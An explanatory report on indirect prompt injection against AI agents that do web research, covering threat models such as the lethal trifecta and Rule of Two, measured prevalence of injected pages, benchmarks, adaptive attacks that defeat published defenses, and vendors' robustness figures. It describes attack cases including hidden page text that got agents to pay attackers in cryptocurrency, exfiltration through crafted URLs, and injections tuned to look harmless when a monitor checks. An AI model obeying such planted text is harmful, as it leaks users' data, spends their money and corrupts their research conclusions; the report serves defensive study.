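# Making web research safe for AI agents that must read untrusted pages

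## What can go wrong when an agent reads an untrusted page?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a search or opening a page, and reads the result, until it has finished the task its user gave it. People use agents to research the open web, for instance to compare products or survey the literature on a disease. Almost everything an agent reads during this research is untrusted content, meaning text or images that neither the user nor a party the user trusts can vouch for. Some of it comes from attackers who want to control the agent. An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker places in content an agent will read, to make the agent follow the attacker instead of its user.

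In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison recalls coining the term "prompt injection" a few years earlier. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also depends on mixing trusted commands with untrusted data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never talks to the model and only leaves text where the model will find it. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023), a workshop paper on compromising real applications built on language models, was an early academic treatment of the indirect form. Researchers have since demonstrated data theft through injected text in many products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat (Willison, 2025). The vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by blocking the path through which the data left, but that does not stop the model from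 following the attacker's text.

### One stream of text

An agent acts through tools, which are functions that the software around the model runs for it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something in the world, for example by sending an email or writing a file. Many agents have both kinds.

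Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best laptop under $1,200 for an architecture student. She has connected it to her account at a shop, and to her email so that it can look up a delivery address. The agent's software starts a document with the developer's standing instructions and adds her request. The model reads this and produces a search query. The software runs the search, appends the results to the document and returns it all to the model. The model picks a retailer's page, and the software appends that page too, including its customer reviews. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article for software engineers, describes this process as growing one large text document, with the model repeatedly working out what should come next.

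After ten steps, strangers have written most of that document. One of the reviews has two lines about the keyboard, then a paragraph instructing AI assistants to recommend a particular machine and search the user's mailbox for her past orders. A human shopper would find this odd and scroll on, but the model receives it in the same form as the user's own request. Google's guidance for developers of browser agents (2026) explains that language models process instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers can label the review as information only, but the label is more text in the same sequence, and the model may not give it the weight they intended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns security teams that retrieved documents may shape an agent's behavior "as directly as user instructions".

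Users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds on a page. Someone who asks it to set up a printer according to the manufacturer's website wants it to follow the steps there, and Willison points out that following instructions in content is what makes these models useful. The model therefore can't ignore every instruction and has to judge which ones serve the user. Its judgment varies from run to run, and an attacker can keep rephrasing the same demand until one version works.

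### Where the text comes from and what it can do

Nathan Parker (2025), writing for the browser's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names three places where an agent can encounter an injection. An attacker may control a whole site, or may post on a legitimate one, as the laptop reviewer did. The text may also arrive in an embedded frame, a part of the page that loads from another company's server and often holds an advertisement. A single page can therefore contain text from several unrelated sources, and an agent that reads the full page reads all of it. The retailer's good reputation doesn't show that its reviewers or advertisers can be trusted.

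The damage takes three forms, and the laptop review could cause any of them. The agent could perform an unauthorized action, such as ordering the reviewer's preferred machine through the user's shop account. It could leak data by sending the user's address or order history to the attacker. Or it could reach a false conclusion and report that the preferred machine is the best buy.

An agent can order a laptop only if it can make purchases, and it can leak an address only if it has access to one. But any research agent can report a false conclusion, because doing so takes only reading and reporting. Users are also least likely to notice this harm, because a manipulated recommendation looks like any other. The attacker may not need to plant an instruction, since Kim and colleagues list malicious data injection, in which the planted text is false or slanted, as an attack in its own right.

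### Why research cannot keep to approved sites

An obvious precaution is to let the agent read only sites that someone has checked. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends this for everyday work with AI tools, using a list of acceptable sources and blocking the rest. The advice is sound and has little downside for a narrow job, such as looking up a function in a vendor's official documentation. But the article acknowledges that research often involves arbitrary web searches, and for that work it recommends separating the risky task from everything else.

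A researcher does not know in advance where the useful sources are. The only record of whether a given laptop's hinge fails after a year may be a thread on a repair forum the user has never heard of, and finding that forum is much of the research. Kim and colleagues place agents on a scale by the external data they accept, from none, through sources fixed in advance, to arbitrary data. Agents that accept arbitrary data can make better-informed decisions, but they are also the most exposed to hostile sources. Web research agents fall into this group almost by definition.

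An approved list of sites also gives less protection than it seems to, because any list long enough to be useful for choosing a laptop would have to include shops, forums and news sites with comment sections, where strangers can post.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A designer who cannot rely on a model to ignore hostile text can still limit what else the agent can do while reading it. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for deciding what to limit. It names three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. If any one is missing, the attacker cannot complete the theft. Willison doubts products that promise to detect attacks instead. They tend to advertise that they catch about 95% of attacks, which he calls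 a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

The laptop agent has private data in the mailbox and untrusted content in the review. It also has an outward channel, even if it can only read pages and cannot send messages or fill in forms. To open a page, the agent sends the page's address to a server, and that address can have the user's postcode added to the end. If the agent follows an injected instruction to open such a link, the server receives the postcode with the request.

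A web research agent therefore has two of the three capabilities built in, and the natural one to remove is access to private data. Removing it completely is hard because the request itself can contain private information, as when a lawyer asks an agent for background on a company her client secretly plans to buy.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

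- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Property C is broader than Willison's outward channel because it covers more than theft. It also includes an agent buying the wrong laptop or deleting a file without sending anything out.

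The laptop agent can satisfy the rule in two ways, both modeled on Meta's examples. As an A-and-C agent, it browses freely in a sandbox, a sealed-off browser with none of the user's logins, and has no information about her except what she typed. It can recommend a laptop, but she has to buy it. As an A-and-B agent, it keeps access to the mailbox and the shop account, but it asks her to confirm every order and opens only addresses that trusted sources have returned, never ones it has composed itself. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through. For example, it could start by browsing the open web, then gain access to internal systems after its ability to communicate is switched off.

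Meta's announcement slightly understates the risk of the A-and-C arrangement. It says an injection has no meaningful impact if it reaches an agent with no sensitive access, but the research assistant in its own example fills out forms on arbitrary sites, and a hijacked assistant could submit spam or false reports to strangers. Meta is more careful about the limits of the rule as a whole, acknowledging that users may approve a warning without reading it and that the rule does not cover what the company calls lower-consequence outcomes, including misinformation in the agent's response.

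For a research agent, that last exclusion matters a great deal, because its response is all it produces. Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI released in June 2026 to limit outgoing network requests, has the same gap. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed it for directly targeting the outward channel, and quoted OpenAI's caution that an injection in a cached web page could still affect the accuracy of an answer. Cutting off one part of the trifecta protects the user's data, but her laptop recommendation may still be wrong.

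### How common injected pages are

For several years, the evidence about injections on real websites was mostly anecdotal. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They reviewed the matches because many pages that contain such phrases are tutorials or news stories about injections. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

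That is about eight pages per million. An agent that opened a hundred random pages per task would encounter an injected page in roughly one task out of 1,200.

Site operators placed about 81% of these injections themselves. Another 18% came in material that third parties supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and under 2% came in comments and other user posts. But the injections in user posts were spread across 81 of the 285 affected hosts.

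To learn more about what injections look like, the team added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. This brought the collection to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The larger total cannot be used to estimate how common injections are, because the team searched those two services specifically for injections.

A person looking at the pages would miss about 87% of the injections in the enlarged collection. About 70% are in places a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. Others are in tiny type or in text the same color as the background. The reviewers could confirm only 236 injections as plainly visible, and many of the rest had disappeared from their pages by the time of the check.

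The aims of these injections are less sinister than the word "attack" suggests. An injection can have more than one aim, so the counts below add up to more than the total number of injections.

| Aim of the injection | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
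| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the agent's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages. Few injections attempt data theft. Promotion is the category that should worry a research agent's user, with 1,040 attempts to promote content or products and 542 attempts to force a citation. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were generally less common among the 10,000 most popular sites, but shopping and job-listing sites had elevated rates even near the top of the ranking. Many injections also persist. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy.

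These figures are lower bounds. The search could find only known phrases in text, so it missed injections in images and probably most of those in languages other than English. It also missed pages behind logins and sites that show an injection to AI agents but a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

Two other scans of the same archive also suggest that serious attacks are still rare. Google's threat intelligence researchers found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, with little sign of the advanced techniques that security researchers have published. They also found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They gave no base count, so the rise may be from a very small number. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Sarah Andrews, 2026) reports a scan of the headers of 217 million web responses for the security company Signals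 Corps. It found 7,959 sites sending text aimed at AI agents, with only 30 injection attempts among them.

An average over the whole web can mislead because agents do not pick pages at random. They open pages that search engines rank highly, and attackers can manipulate those rankings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case that the security company Zscaler documented in 2026. Attackers built a page that imitated the documentation of a Python library and pushed it up the search results. They included text, hidden from human readers, telling any AI agent working on a coding task that it had to buy a $3 license key to fix an error, with instructions for paying them in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 language models, and the agent made the payment when running on four of them.

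In a related campaign, attackers tried to influence the agent's conclusions. They copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address and hid instructions to treat the copy as the authoritative site and rank it first. In Zscaler's tests, two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. No model was fooled when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site.

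## How are attack success and lost usefulness measured?

Four of 26 models sent money after reading Zscaler's fake documentation page. A developer cannot tell from that count how her own agent would fare after attackers had rewritten the page a few times, or how many ordinary tasks it would fail if she installed a defense. Researchers report the danger as an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts in which a specified attacker reaches their goal in a specified test. They report usefulness mainly as *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes correctly. Small changes in the test set-up can change either number substantially.

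### One attempt or many

Suppose the injected laptop review has a 1% chance of success each time an agent reads it, independently of the other attempts. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If 100 shoppers send their agents to the page, the attacker gets those 100 attempts without doing any more work.

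Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that ignored a text once will often ignore it again, but an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who repeats the same text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model failed at least once, and the rate of successful attacks ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

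A perfect score on a short test is also weak evidence. If a tester draws 56 attacks at random from a large collection and all of them fail, the tester can rule out only success rates above about 5.2%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. If 5% of the whole collection worked, all 56 attacks would still fail about 6% of the time (0.95^56). At that 5% rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

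Even that limit holds only if the next attacker draws from the same collection of attacks. A *fixed* or *static* attack is a text that someone wrote before the test, often for a different system. The tester designs or optimizes an *adaptive* attack against the particular defense. A low ASR against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defense will resist adaptive ones, as the published results below show.

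### Assuming that the injection works

Some testers assume that the attacker already has a good injection instead of searching for one. *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on sandboxing browser agents, tests whether its sandbox stops 12 scripts that carry out an attacker's goals directly on a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The scripts stand in for an agent that the attacker fully controls. This is close to assuming a *worst-case attacker*, who chooses the full output of any model that has read untrusted content.

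A defense that holds under this assumption can be guaranteed by design, and the 56-trial calculation does not apply to it. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), for example, the agent never reads untrusted text and receives only answers of a fixed type from a separate model that does. The measured ASR was 0%, against 17% (plus or minus 8 points) for the same agent with no defense. According to the paper, the 17% is a lower bound because stronger attacks could raise it, while the 0% follows from the design.

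The reasoning is sound, within limits. The tester with 56 failures is unsure because some untried attack might have worked. If the software lets only a date through, no wording on the page can carry an instruction to the agent, so there is no unknown rate to estimate. The guarantee can still fail if a programmer makes a mistake or an assumption is false, and a reviewer has to look for those problems directly. It also covers only what it states, so the date may still be wrong.

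### What a defense costs

An agent that refuses to open any page has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but it can't do web research. Testers therefore also measure *benign utility*, the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it, with and without the defense. The difference is the usefulness lost to the defense.

For a filter, much of the lost usefulness comes from false positives, clean pages that it wrongly blocks. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of clean pages would remove about one page from every hundred-page research task, while at the average rate that Khodayari and colleagues found, only one such task in 1,200 would include an injected page. The real difference may be smaller, but a researcher would notice the missing pages long before the filter caught its first attack.

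A defense can also make an agent less useful in ways that a completion rate doesn't measure. It may stop to ask for the user's approval, or make extra model calls, which take time and money. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts approvals and turns (steps of the agent's loop) alongside ASR and completed tasks. On simulated websites, its defended agent, Prudentia, needed no approvals and took about as many turns as a basic agent. With OpenAI's o1 model, Prudentia finished 85.4% of the GitLab tasks, compared with 62.5% for the basic agent.

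The agent was more useful with Prudentia than without it in the 48 GitLab test cases. But each case pairs a user's task with an injection, and the injections may have caused some of the basic agent's failures. If so, Prudentia's lead reflects protection from sabotage and doesn't show how much usefulness the defense would sacrifice when there is no attack.

Task completion under attack can also overstate how much usefulness a defense removes. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense for WebMCP, a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools directly to agents. In 80 runs with malicious tool descriptions and no defense, the agent completed 66 of the users' tasks. With the defense it completed 56, but part of that gap came from the attack raising the undefended score. The agent completed only 61 tasks when there was no attack. In a checkout scenario, the malicious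 tool had a fitting name that led the agent through more of the purchase.

The loss is five tasks relative to the no-attack baseline, which could easily be chance (p = 0.48). Lee and colleagues rightly conclude that all comparisons of utility should use that baseline, but 80 runs are too few to show that the defense does not reduce usefulness. A rough 95% interval runs from a gain of about 8 percentage points to a loss of about 20.

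Task completion under attack is still worth reporting as a measure of sabotage, because an attacker can ruin the agent's work even without stealing anything. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) found that attacks on eight web agents cut completion of users' tasks from 61.9% to 44.4%.

### AgentDojo

Many of the published figures come from the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. A user might ask the agent to pay the bill in a file, while text that an attacker controls tells it to send as much money as possible to another account. The first version had 97 user tasks, which were paired with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the number of pairs has since grown to over 900.

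Ordinary code scores the agent by checking its answer and the state of the simulated accounts, for instance to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report benign utility, utility under attack, and *targeted ASR*, the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

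Their experiments show how much a single ASR depends on details. One baseline attack on GPT-4o succeeded 45.8% of the time, but only 23.7% when its text addressed the model as Claude. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the rate by about ten points. The setting mattered even more. Attacks succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack tasks, where the agent also browses web pages and attackers control much of what it reads. Of the four settings, this is the most like web research.

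### WASP

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) moves the test into a browser, using working copies of GitLab and the forum site Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can post an issue or comment but cannot alter the page around it. The attacker has 21 possible goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing her email address. The benchmark combines each goal with two simple user tasks and two styles of injection, which makes 84 test cases.

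WASP separates an agent that starts to obey from one that finishes the job. A language model reads the agent's actions and reasoning to decide whether the injection diverted it, and fixed rules check whether the attacker's goal came about. The gap between these two rates was large:

| Model running the agent | Started to obey | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
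| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 17% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank instructions by source | 54% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, reading pages as text | 32% | 1% | 82% |

The agents ran on different software, so the rows don't cleanly rank the models. They do show why a low rate of completed attacks doesn't mean an agent is safe. Many agents started doing what the attacker wanted, then clicked the wrong button or lost track of the goal. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence", and it disappears as agents improve. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) adds that an agent may appear to resist an injection only because following it takes too much work.

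A developer deciding whether to deploy an agent today can better measure harm by how often attackers achieve their goals. How often the agent starts to obey an attacker is more informative about whether the model can tell its user from a stranger, and this measure is less likely to go out of date.

Neither benchmark tests research well. In WASP, the user asks the agent to add a comment or a vote. AgentDojo's tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, but its searches cover at most about 7,000 tokens of data, and a long report may depend on many times that. The scoring also relies on a correct answer or a visible change in an account, and a question like which laptop to buy has neither. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a closely related attack, in which a hotel listing causes the agent to recommend that hotel, and which even stronger forms of isolation would not prevent.

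A fair test for a research agent would compare the reports it writes with and without the hostile page in terms of which product it recommends, which sources it cites and what it leaves out. Someone would have to grade those reports, and if a language model did it, an injection might again fool the judge.

### The Attacker Moves Second

By 2025, many defenses had excellent scores on benchmarks like these. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them with attacks adapted to each. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

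The defenses work in four ways:

- Prompting: Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an automatically optimized safety prompt.
- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
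- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel checks whether a page stops a model from repeating a hidden key. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls anyway.

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to misuse the model, so the other 10 of the 12 defenses are relevant to web research.

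The team used four kinds of attack. Three are automated and repeatedly propose a text, score the result and improve the text. The search attack has a language model rewrite the most promising candidates. The reinforcement-learning attack also trains the attacking model on its successes. The gradient attack uses the target model's internal calculations to choose words. The team tried it only on RPO because they found this type of attack unreliable. For the fourth kind, they held a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

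The AgentDojo results for two models appear below. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with the benchmark. The adaptive figure is the share of scenarios where the search found a working injection within 800 tries.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed without attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
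| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini in every row, including the one with no defense, so even a useless filter could have appeared perfectly secure in that test. PIGuard did best against the adaptive search on Gemini, but with it the agent finished only 38 of the 97 ordinary tasks, down from 72.

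The other defenses did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case the team tried, and its ASR was 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

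Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacking model knew how the defense worked. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without that knowledge. Given a full description of MELON, the attacking model wrote injections that did nothing harmful whenever the agent was only summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Human participants as a group succeeded in all 29 scenarios used to compare them with the search attack, which succeeded in 69%. But the participants' success rate per submission was often tiny, such as about 0.2% against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 0.2% even though a determined attacker would still get through. Rates per submission can also be misleading because beginners and people who spam the entry form count as much as experts. The rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3%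 without it, although the filter is very unlikely to have made the agent so much weaker.

One limit of these results is that the search attack used each filter's confidence score, which someone posting a laptop review normally can't see, although an attacker can run a publicly available filter themselves. More importantly, Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because the attacks were certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model or filter to recognize hostile text, but not against restricting what the agent can do. The team does warn that fixed plans suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

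### Adaptive tests in 2026

Later tests mostly support that division. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defense configurations, all trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defense that succeeded used ordinary code to check each response before the user received it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This works for secrets that a developer can list in advance, but no comparable check exists for a false conclusion in a report.

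*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) objects that researchers had tested defenses that restrict an agent's actions on fixed benchmarks, as they had earlier done with filters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence by running an adaptive version of AgentDojo on ten defenses and five models. With GPT-4o-mini, five defenses had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but adaptive attacks got past all of them except Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls. The attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28%.

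That 28% is far below the 49% and 71% in the table above for the same filter, but the target models and attackers both differ. In AutoDojo, the attacker sees only how often an injection succeeds, has a small budget, and must write one text that works on agents with different requests. This is a fair model of someone posting a review. The attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* is closer to a well-funded specialist, and a developer needs to decide which attacker to plan for.

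Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content said, without naming an action, than when the request spelled out the action or all its details. Research requests usually leave much for the agent to find out, so scores from precisely worded tasks may understate how often attacks on a research agent would succeed.

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) is one of two projects that brought adaptive attacks to browsing agents. It criticizes WASP for placing injections in hand-picked locations. The MUZZLE system tracks which parts of a page the agent attends to and places the injected text there. It found 44 attacks on four web applications, including three that crossed from one application to another, but this count comes without a success rate.

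Huang and colleagues report that, across nine simulated websites, their adaptive attacker succeeded 20.4% of the time and a non-adaptive one 15.2%. The gain is small compared with those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, probably because the attacker could only choose among attack plans that fit a predefined format, and the malicious change had to remain in place when the agent stopped. The average includes attacks written into the user's own request, so it doesn't measure only attacks from hostile web pages.

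By late 2026, the attacks in older tests rarely succeeded against the best models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that attacks from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To find out whether the problem was solved, the Google DeepMind team had a swarm of AI agents write injections. The agents worked in teams that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts.

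They also changed what counts as a successful attack. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal was to make the agent take a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording someone's vital signs while booking a tutor. A model may refuse to delete a project because it recognizes the danger, and a harmless goal removes that clue. The test therefore measures whether the model follows an attacker's instructions rather than whether anyone gets hurt, although an attacker might chain harmless steps into a harmful one. The team also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models.

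The swarm reliably found working injections, even for models that had done well on public benchmarks. Every target's resistance fell when the team gave the attackers a more capable model. An unchanged agent can therefore score worse a year later, when attackers have better models to write injections.

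## How well do current models resist injected instructions on their own?

The best models now resist most attacks from older tests, partly because their developers train them to, but Google DeepMind's swarm could still break them. Developers of research agents need to know how far to rely on that training when the model has no other defense against the pages it reads.

### How developers train for resistance

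A model reads everything as one sequence, but developers can train it to give some parts more weight than others. In an *instruction hierarchy*, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything the agent finds on a page or gets back from a tool. Developers teach this ranking with examples in which the levels conflict. In the laptop case, they would reward the model for finishing the comparison and ignoring the instruction to search the mailbox. The model also needs examples without a conflict, because if it only ever saw hostile instructions on pages, it might learn to ignore every instruction on a page, including the printer manufacturer's set-up steps that its user asked it to follow.

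Anthropic trains its Claude models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The company plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognizing them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounds official or urgent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, OpenAI uses an attacking agent named GPT-Red to generate injections automatically and trains the model against them. The training also aims to keep the model able to finish legitimate tasks.

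Models still resist instructions from hostile pages less reliably than those from hostile users. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-priority instructions and 99.79% of indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation, with low failure rates for direct attacks and higher rates for attacks through tools and external content. Injected instructions are probably harder to resist because they can look like the next step of the user's task, whereas a user who contradicts the developer does so openly.

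A developer who can't retrain a model can mark external text in the prompt instead. *Spotlighting* either puts markers around a page's text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. It adds almost no overhead, but adaptive attacks often got past it in the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues.

### The laboratories' own tests

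In November 2025, Anthropic published results of prompt injection attacks on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. An automated attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment, trying and combining many techniques known to work. Anthropic tested each model alone, with the extension's original safeguards, and with improved ones. The main safeguards are classifiers, which scan incoming content for injections and adjust Claude's behavior when they find one.

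| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

These are shares of individual attacks, so the 1.4% for Opus 4.5 doesn't mean the attacker failed in 98.6% of the environments. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 76% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the weaker environments. Still, Anthropic calls even a 1% rate a meaningful risk.

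Better training explains only part of the improvement. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 lowered the attack success rate for the model alone from 13.8% to 8.0%, and improved safeguards, including classifiers, lowered it further to 1.4%. A developer who builds a research agent on Opus 4.5 without those classifiers gets the model with the 8.0% rate.

The figures for 2026 come mostly from system cards. VentureBeat reported on the card that Anthropic released in February with Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder covered the one for Claude Opus 5. The web page *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes results for Claude Mythos Preview. The tests in the table below had different attackers and settings, so their results can't be used to rank the models.

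| Model | Test | Trials | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a whole computer, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, no safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browsing, no safeguards | 148 in total | 0.68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |
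| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections from GPT-Red | Average per query | 0.21% |

In the Opus 4.6 rows, the attacker's success rate rises from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. If attempts were independent, it would reach about 86% after only ten. Some scenarios must therefore fall quickly, while roughly a fifth withstand all 200 attempts. This is better than if attempts were independent, but a user can't tell which kind of scenario her agent is in.

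No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule from the previous section, that result is compatible with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, and the next attacker may use different ones. The Decoder's suggestion that Anthropic may have solved injection in the browser is therefore too strong. Still, models are getting better at resisting injection. Anthropic reports that in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 most in injection robustness, in coding and computer use as well as browsing.

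OpenAI's rate fell from 3.77% for the previous model to 0.21%. However, GPT-Red supplied attacks for both training and the test, so the new model may have become very good at resisting GPT-Red's attacks in particular.

A model that does well against conventional injections can still follow instructions that appear to come from other agents. In another experiment in the GPT-6 card, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so 52% isn't a typical rate.

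### Attacks from public competitions

Outside tests are valuable because laboratories choose the attackers in their own tests. The largest outside test of 2026 is the public competition with 272,000 attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported the results, and their team includes staff of the security company Gray Swan, of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and of the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Human attackers still matter because, according to Anthropic, human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Nasr and colleagues also found this.

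Gray Swan turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. OpenAI used 1,810 of them, from competitions in the first months of 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, also with 15 attempts, as 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

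Anthropic's 2.0% can't safely be compared with OpenAI's 8.5%, because the two companies may have used different selections of attacks or different safeguards. Comparisons within each company's results are safe, and in both cases each new model cut the rate by more than half.

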